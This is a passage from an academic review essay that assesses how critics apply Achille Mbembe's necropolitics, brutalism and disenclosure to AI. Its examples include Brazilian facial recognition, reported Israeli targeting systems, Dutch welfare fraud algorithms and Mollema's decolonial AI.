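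The part of Pele and Mulholland's paper that best supports their thesis does not mention Mbembe. In the Brazilian state of Bahia, police receive an alert when a face on camera matches a wanted person's by more than 90%. The system had led to about 200 arrests and some serious mistakes. Police seized a seventeen-year-old in a metro station on someone else's drug-trafficking warrant. They also stopped a twenty-five-year-old man with special needs. According to a headline in the paper's footnotes, his mother said that an officer had put a gun to his head. A wrong match that brings an armed officer does expose someone to death, and Pele and Mulholland say that such errors fall on Black and poor Brazilians.

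They also argue that missing data can be necropolitical. Brazil's federal government tried to withhold daily figures on Covid-19 infections and deaths, and its first reports on the epidemic left out race, which the law required them to include. As a result, deaths among Black, brown and Indigenous people were underreported. This fits the third condition almost literally, since the state did not count those deaths. It is less clear whether the missing figures also caused deaths, and the case concerns record-keeping more than algorithms.

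### Can "death" mean any serious harm?

The brackets in "(social) death" let Pele and Mulholland apply the term to both a drone strike and a camera in the metro. The obvious objection is that the term then no longer distinguishes between them. Other terms already exist for the lesser harm. Mohamed and colleagues call a wrongful stop by police "algorithmic oppression", which describes the harm just as well.

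Mbembe's own text is the best defence of Pele and Mulholland's position. He describes living people whose "conditions of life" give them the status of the "living-dead". In his account of the plantation, he also uses "social death", the sociologist Orlando Patterson's term for the enslaved person's loss of kin and of any recognised place in society. A critic can therefore apply necropolitics to people whom nobody has killed.

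But this defence relies on a demanding standard. Mbembe describes social death on the plantation as expulsion from humanity altogether, and he places the living dead in a world of weapons built for maximum destruction. A refugee confined for years in a camp without legal status might meet that standard, but a commuter whose face a company has scanned does not.

### Borders

Heidi Sincuba takes the widest view in *Algorithmic Necropolitics*, a chapter published by the University of Johannesburg, writing that necropower "doesn't require physical death, but a state of living death". Sincuba began the text while travelling in Sweden, and reports being treated there like "a lower-class citizen". The chapter describes borders as "deathspaces" where states test drones, thermal cameras and biometric identification on migrants with little oversight. Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024)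 also treats border technology as a form of algorithmic necropolitics.

Borders are a more promising case than the metro because people do die there, and Sincuba points to the graves along border sites. States decide who may cross, and race and nationality affect who has to take the dangerous route. But the chapter does not identify an algorithm behind these deaths. Its main Swedish example is the government's 2016 announcement that it would send back up to 80,000 asylum seekers, which Sincuba calls a declaration of the "right to kill". Ministers made that decision, and Sincuba does not say what part software played. The argument would need evidence, for example, that a surveillance system pushed migrants onto a deadlier route, or that a risk score led to a person being sent back and killed.

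### Choosing targets in Gaza

Algorithms are linked more directly to killing in military targeting. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army was using a program called Lavender to find suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. According to Clarno's summary of the report in *Israel's AI Powered Weaponry* (2025), Lavender uses surveillance data to score every person in Gaza from 1 to 100, with a higher score meaning a greater probability of belonging to an armed faction. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) puts Lavender's error rate at 10%.

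*Artificial Intelligence and the Orchestration of Palestinian Life and Death* (Fathallah, 2025) describes how the army reportedly used the scores. Anyone who scored above a threshold went onto the list of targets, and when officers ran out of names, they lowered the threshold. A second program, Where's Daddy, alerted them when a target was at home so they could bomb the house. Officers also had permission to kill civilians in pursuit of militants.

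If these reports are right, all three conditions hold. The army sets the threshold, people above it are liable to be killed, and the army treats the deaths of those around them as acceptable. The Israeli military disputes part of this, saying that analysts check whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Careful checking would weaken the case for the third condition but would not affect the first two. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cautions that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The details are therefore less certain than the program's existence.

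Mbembe had called the occupation of Palestine the most accomplished form of necropower two decades before Lavender became public. His concept therefore needs little adaptation here, and Gouws (2025) recommends it for Gaza on grounds that don't depend on AI. In *Algorithmic Death-World*, Fathallah (2026) uses Mbembe to argue more specifically that Israel needs Palestinians alive because their calls, movements and faces supply the data that its targeting systems run on. On this account, their deaths then supply more data, which helps to refine those systems and sell them abroad as "battle-tested".

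This argument adds to Mbembe by joining an economy that needs living people as sources of data with a power that kills them, a combination that looked difficult. The claim that living people serve as sources of data is well supported. Fathallah's 2025 essay describes cameras at checkpoints and a language model trained on 100 billion words of Arabic from intercepted private conversations. The evidence that killing also supplies data is weaker. The best example in the essay is a company representative's remark that a guided bomb system can learn from "earlier launches", which shows that strikes produce data but not that the deaths themselves do. Fathallah also warns against blaming AI alone, since that would hide the institutions that chose to use it.

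### Other theories of disposable people

Mbembe is one of several thinkers who try to explain how societies come to treat some people as expendable. Eugene Brennan's *Necropolitics and Surplus Life* compares Mbembe's account with three alternatives: the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's "bare life", Marxist work on surplus populations, and the Afropessimist idea of social death. The article is about political theory, but the comparison is also relevant to how scholars write about algorithms.

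McQuillan and Sincuba both merge Mbembe's ideas with those of Agamben, for whom bare life is a body stripped of political and civil existence. For Brennan, an important difference is that Agamben's theory leaves no room for sacrifice, while Mbembe shows that it has a structural role in necropolitics. This difference matters for one of McQuillan's own examples, a newspaper commentator's suggestion that Covid-19 might benefit the economy by "culling elderly dependents". The commentator is arguing for giving up some people for the good of the rest, which the concept of bare life doesn't account for.

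For Marxists, people become surplus when capital no longer needs their labour. Fathallah starts from a version of this idea, taken from Clarno, in which Israel came to rely less on Palestinian workers and so had less reason to keep them. Andrew Fitzgerald's *Death by Data* (2025) does not use Mbembe. It explains both American drone strikes and Israeli targeting through abstraction, the process by which capitalism replaces particular people with quantities. The theory accounts well for an Israeli analyst's remark that the work was "like a factory", where superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. It explains less well why these particular populations end up on the lists, and Mbembe's history of race and the colony helps explain that.

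Brennan mainly criticizes Mbembe for jumping abruptly from political analysis to abstract ethical appeals. Critics of algorithms who want a remedy have to look elsewhere, and they disagree about what it should be. Pele and Mulholland call for regulation and the rule of law. McQuillan dismisses AI governance as "timid" and puts his hopes in workers' councils and people's assemblies.

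## What does a critique of AI built mainly on Mbembe look like?

Critics who use Mbembe to condemn algorithms usually take their remedies from someone else, but Warmhold Jan Thomas Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* takes its remedy from Mbembe too. Mollema argues that decolonising AI means removing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI erects or reinforces. He cites four of Mbembe's texts, chiefly *Out of the Dark Night* and *The Earthly Community* (2022), a short book on how people might share the planet with other living things and with machines. He does not cite *Necropolitics*, *Critique of Black Reason* or *Brutalism*.

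### Techno-molecular colonialism

Mollema takes his diagnosis from *The Earthly Community*, where Mbembe writes of "techno-molecular colonialism". Mollema explains this as colonial extraction combined with capitalism and extended to the "molecular" level of human behaviour and the Earth's ecosystems. Companies in this market treat both people and ore as raw material. They predict what a person will do next and dig up minerals for the machines that make the prediction. They can also profit from disasters that the market helped to cause.

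Mollema uses "molecular" as a metaphor when applying it to predictions of behaviour, but the word may once have been closer to its literal meaning. Ilea (2025), in *Algorithms, Necropolitics, and the Ethics of the Passerby*, quotes a passage of *Necropolitics* in which Mbembe draws on Margarida Mendes's "Molecular Colonialism" (2017), whose subjects include climate change, biodiversity loss and genetically engineered organisms.

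Mbembe's own text is even more general and names no company or system. In *The Earthly Community*, an excerpt that e-flux published before the book, Mbembe (2021) predicts that the computational world "will generate calamities of its own". He describes "government by capture", in which "mutant powers" continuously annex the flows of life. Mollema therefore has to take the detail from other sources, such as Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's map of everything behind an Amazon Echo speaker, from mines and badly paid data labelling to electronic waste.

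Mollema calls the whole arrangement "AI colonialism". It overlaps with Couldry and Mejias's data colonialism, but he emphasises the injustices that arise when organisations build and use AI.

### Three reasons for decolonising AI

Mollema's political reason is that AI strengthens digital capitalism. Better models and faster chips let companies profit from anything they can turn into data, and he sees the resulting inequality as a continuation of the colonial economy.

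Mollema's ecological reason is that AI's use of electricity and of metals such as lithium, cobalt and nickel harms southern countries for the benefit of northern ones. He adds that presenting AI as a solution to climate change makes the problem seem less urgent. The colonial parallel is clearest here, although other industries use the same metals and he doesn't estimate how much of the damage is due to AI.

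The epistemic reason is that AI presents Western knowledge and values as universal. Models trained on past data repeat old stereotypes as facts. Mollema thinks the usual fixes, such as correcting bias or explaining "black boxes", distract from the underlying social problem.

Mbembe contributes mainly to the remedy and little to these three arguments. Mollema quotes Mbembe's definition of computation for the political reason, cites him on mining and waste for the ecological one, and doesn't cite him for the epistemic one. A reader could accept all three without having heard of Mbembe.

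### Disenclosure

Mbembe borrows the word "disenclosure" from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy and uses it to interpret Fanon. Fanon argued that colonial rule ties a person's supposed inferiority to their skin, so that the colonised come to see themselves through the coloniser's eyes. On Mbembe's reading, decolonisation gives them back their own image of themselves and the full humanity that colonial rule denied them. Both changes remove barriers within the self and between the self and the world, including race, which is itself an "enclosure of the world".

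Mbembe wants disenclosure to keep differences connected, as "entangled folds of the whole", rather than separate them. Mollema thinks an isolated local attempt to decolonise AI is doomed.

For AI, this would change several stages of the work:

- **Design:** developers would have to consider who makes a system and where, and give weight to the knowledge of the people it affects.
- **Production:** companies would repair the ecosystems they depend on, and would make AI sustainable before anyone promoted it as good for society or the climate.
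- **Deployment:** local policies and safeguards would stop a system from creating new barriers.

Mollema calls the result "technologies of disenclosure", meaning software and objects that abolish boundaries and obstruct new oppressive ones, but he gives no example.

Mollema wants to abolish oppressive boundaries, but some boundaries protect people. Privacy law puts one around personal data, and a community does the same when it refuses to let a company copy its recordings. Mollema needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. He could use the philosopher Iris Marion Young's definition of domination, which he already adopts, as the obstruction of a group's self-determination. By that test, the community's refusal is legitimate and a secret blacklist is not. The idea of a border also works less well for ecology. A mine can enclose land that people used to share, but carbon emissions are a different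 kind of harm.

### Joining Mbembe to other critics

Mohamed and colleagues do not mention Mbembe in "Decolonial AI", so Mollema makes that link himself. He values their proposal of reverse tutelage because the people a system harms can help its developers recognise colonial harm. But he worries that if the North "allows" the South to take part, it will repeat the old narrative of Western beneficence. He therefore extends the proposal to any group that AI affects, including oppressed groups in rich countries. The amendment is sensible, but it doesn't depend on Mbembe.

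Mollema also thinks disenclosure can absorb Quijano's call "to cease being what we are not". The two ideas fit together well as accounts of how colonised people regain a sense of who they are, but less well as theories of history. Quijano distinguished coloniality from colonialism, whereas Mollema agrees with Ndlovu-Gatsheni that the two words tend to refer to the same situation. Mollema leaves out Mbembe's disagreement with Mignolo over the return to Indigenous knowledge.

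Mollema takes from Couldry and Mejias the idea of a continuity between historical colonialism and digital capitalism. He also answers the objection that data extraction lacks colonialism's physical violence. He finds it "laughable" to place these technologies outside colonial violence when police and armies use them to find, classify and imprison people. This is a stronger reply than Couldry and Mejias's own, but it covers only coercive uses and does not show that a company that records clicks is doing anything violent.

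Mollema also makes Mbembe too revolutionary. He writes that Mbembe and Fanon both saw decolonisation as inherently violent, and that decolonising AI has limited value unless it is revolutionary. Kevin Okoth's London Review of Books essay on Mbembe describes almost the opposite. According to Okoth, Mbembe rejects Fanon's idea that the colonised must kill the coloniser to become subjects, prefers deliberation to force, and calls his own position a "politics of life".

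### Does disenclosure help in practice?

Mollema writes that new concepts should be discarded if they don't help people think and intervene in the world. His most concrete case is SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system that he says burdened ethnic minorities with unfair debts and separated children from their families.

He seems to have merged two Dutch cases. SyRI combined government databases to flag possible welfare and tax fraud, and a court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 for violating the right to private life. The debts and separations came from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a different risk model. His argument fits the benefits scandal better.

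Under Mohamed and colleagues' framework, that scandal would count as algorithmic oppression, and reverse tutelage would mean parents teaching officials what went wrong. Disenclosure draws attention instead to the barriers. The tax authority divided parents it trusted from parents it suspected, and kept the suspected ones from learning why. Someone who starts with those barriers will ask whether the state should sort parents by suspicion at all before asking whether the model sorts them fairly. The first question is useful, and work on bias can miss it.

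However, Mollema does not ask this question about the case. He counts the separated families among "the wretched of AI", a phrase adapted from Fanon, and calls for their empowerment. He cites McQuillan's people's councils, an institution that could give them power, as an example of reverse tutelage. His practical proposals therefore come from McQuillan and from Mohamed and colleagues, and their purpose is disenclosure. In the SyRI case, judges used existing human rights law to remove the barrier.

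### The Abiola lecture

Scholars of Africa have responded to Mbembe's ideas about technology more critically than Mollema has. Mbembe gave the Abiola lecture, "Future Knowledges", at the African Studies Association's 2016 annual meeting, and the *African Studies Review* later published a set of responses. The introduction to these, *Decolonizing the Virtual* (Newell and Pype, 2021), summarises the lecture, which was still unpublished.

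Mbembe began with South African students' calls to decolonise the university and argued that new technology was changing what counts as knowledge. He used "afro-computation" to describe the revolution that mobile phones had brought to Africa, and connected it with his view that older African ideas about objects anticipated today's closeness between people and devices. He also claimed that "software is remaking the human".

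Newell and Pype find it peculiar to say that software rules society, because programs carry out tasks that designers chose. People who let software guide them are therefore accepting those designers' intentions. Another respondent, Peter Bloom, warns that the spread of smartphones lets global centres of wealth appropriate African data.

*Digitality and Decolonization* (Bernal, 2021) focuses more on the relationships that phones make possible than on how people relate to their phones. Bernal, an anthropologist, has studied the websites of Eritreans living abroad, who took up the internet early because they already had busy networks across several countries. She suggests that digital media have brought social life in the global North closer to an African model, since people who had learned to think of themselves as independent individuals now also spend their lives maintaining networks. Gig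 work has also made northern employment more like Africa's informal economies.

This idea is tentative and relies heavily on one diaspora. It resembles Mbembe's "becoming Black of the world", since in both, an African experience comes before everyone else's. But Bernal credits the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff, who argue in "Theory from the South" that global trends can begin in the South.

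She disagrees with Mbembe most clearly about his optimism, which surprises her because he also wrote "Necropolitics". She asks, "What happens when necropolitics are digitized?" and points to governments that shut down the internet during political unrest, and to Ethiopia's reported use of spyware against Ethiopians in the United States. Neither example involves AI or a killing, so they don't answer her question. Her own term "infopolitics", partly inspired by necropolitics, describes them better. It refers to power that works through secrecy, censorship and control over whose account people believe.

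Bernal also complains that Mbembe writes as if everyone shared equally in computational culture, when a few companies and states, notably the United States and China, dominate it. She hopes that limits on collecting personal data will give safer options to people who come late to digital life. Disenclosure would have to leave boundaries of this kind in place.

### Algorithms and the passerby

Ilea combines Mbembe's concepts of necropolitics, brutalism and the earthly community in one account of algorithms. She begins with *Nexus* (2024), in which Yuval Noah Harari argues that more information does not necessarily bring more truth. For example, printing spread a witch-hunting manual through dozens of editions, while Copernicus's book had a print run of only 400. In 2017 a Facebook campaign amplified hatred in Myanmar. Harari proposes building systems that can correct their own mistakes. Ilea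 doubts that this is enough, because technology has become inescapable and keeps creating new divisions between people.

She uses Mbembe to describe those divisions. Drones, sensors, databases and biometric checks produce a border that is "mobile, portable, and omnipresent". In her account, necropolitics is the danger that humanity will turn into a necropolis, and brutalism is the extraction of everything the planet has. The alternative is the earthly community, which depends on an "ethics of the passerby", in which people belong to a place because they live in it or pass through it, whatever their birth or race. Mbembe connects this with Kant's principle that a stranger arriving in another's land has a right not to be treated as an enemy.

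Ilea says little about specific algorithms. She recommends "the rejection of lethal algorithms" but does not identify any. Her necropolis also threatens the entire human race, which loses Mbembe's point that those in power mark particular groups as disposable. She could have used Myanmar to test necropolitics by asking who controlled the platform, whom the campaign put in danger and whether anyone with power cared, but she uses it only as an example of how harmful information spreads.

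### Why do critics use brutalism less than necropolitics?

Ilea's article is a rare attempt to apply brutalism to algorithms, but it makes little use of the concept. Ilea cites *Brutalism* once, without a page number, and quotes Mbembe almost entirely from *Necropolitics* and *La communauté terrestre*, the French version of *The Earthly Community*. Mollema discusses borderisation, one of the main themes of *Brutalism*, without citing the book.

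Necropolitics has spread much further. Writers on welfare, facial recognition and war use it, and *Genocídio, necropolítica e inteligência artificial* (2025) combines it with the work of the Brazilian activist Abdias Nascimento. The article argues that racial exclusion, which once relied on explicit laws, now operates automatically under the guise of algorithmic efficiency.

Timing explains part of the difference. The English translation of *Brutalism* came out only in January 2024, the month Mollema submitted his paper, though critics could already read the book in French. Another reason is that necropolitics comes from a short essay and is easier to test against a case.

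Necropolitics and brutalism also overlap. In *Like knowledge, ignorance is a form of power*, an excerpt from *Brutalism*, Mbembe (2024) describes forces at the interface of bodies and machines that people expect to kill quickly, efficiently and "cleanly". The description fits military AI, but critics of such weapons can already use necropolitics and gain little from a second term. Brutalism has an obvious audience in architecture. In *Achille Mbembe, Brutalism*, Bertocci asks what part the discipline could play in building a "common home".

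### Is *Brutalism* too abstract?

Okoth reports in the London Review of Books that critics have accused Mbembe of a "frustrating level of abstraction", and he considers *Brutalism* Mbembe's most self-indulgent book. The charge of abstraction is serious for anyone who wants to use the book against AI companies, because a theory in which everything extracts from everything else makes it hard to say who is responsible.

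Okoth also objects on political grounds. Mbembe shows that the global North still takes Africa's resources, then concludes that Europe "will have to bear responsibility for its actions". Okoth is astonished at how much this relies on the West's goodwill. A critic of AI who followed Mbembe here would have to hope that companies will voluntarily give up cheap minerals and data.

The best defence against the charge of abstraction is that *Brutalism* is not meant to be an empirical study. Coates (2025) notes that Mbembe calls it a "fresco" and denies that it is sociology, political economy or history. That excuses the missing detail, but critics then can't cite the book as evidence of what AI does. Ekotto finds it "densely packed yet illuminating" and values particular observations, such as the idea that people now prize security above freedom, but would have liked more about African artists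 and writers. Coates also worries that Mbembe's picture of "ancient" African thought relies on colonial ethnography. This weakens Mbembe's proposal that such thought can guide how people live with digital technology.

Okoth himself suggests a more concrete use for the book. He supplements its account of surplus populations with the historian Michael Denning's idea of "wageless life", which can include "microworkers" in refugee camps. Microwork is much the same as the ghost work that Mohamed and colleagues describe. Its presence in the camps contradicts Mbembe's claim that capital cannot exploit such people at all, but it also connects the border, the camp and the computer, as *Brutalism* does. Researchers could visit the camps to find out who sets the tasks, what the work pays and whether people there have any other way to earn money.
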